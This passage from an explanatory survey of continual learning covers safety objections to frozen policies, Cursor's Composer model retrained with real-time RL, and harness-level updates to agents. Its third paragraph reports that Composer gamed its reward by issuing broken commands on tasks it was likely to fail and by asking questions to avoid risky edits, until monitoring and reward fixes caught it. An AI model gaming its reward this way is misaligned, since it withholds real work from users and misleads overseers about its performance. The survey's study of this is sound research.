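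Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen policy is also unsafe, because it degrades as the environment changes or depends on people to step in. They recommend monitoring the agent continually and keeping a fallback policy ready. Their objection applies much less to a policy that engineers test, release and replace on a schedule than to one that stays frozen indefinitely. Safety research in this setting has to measure more than reward. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports safety costs and forgetting as well as reward.

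### Language-model agents

Cursor has since extended its approach to Composer, a language model that edits code and runs commands for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version trains on billions of tokens of real use and has to pass a set of tests before release. In a controlled comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

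The model also learned to exploit its reward. The training system at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Monitoring caught the second problem, and engineers corrected the reward in both cases. People still decided what counted as success and which versions to release. Composer was thus retrained very frequently under supervision, and its record supports both training on fresh data and testing between updates.

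Other language-model agents adapt without any change to the model's weights. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) updates the harness, the software around the model, and tests the results on household tasks in a text world, on text and image problems, and in the game Minecraft. It limits how much each update may lower performance on a set of anchor tasks. Setting the limit to zero favours stability, and removing it favours learning new things. Even with fixed weights, the agent can forget, because a revision that helps with a new task may hurt performance on an old one.
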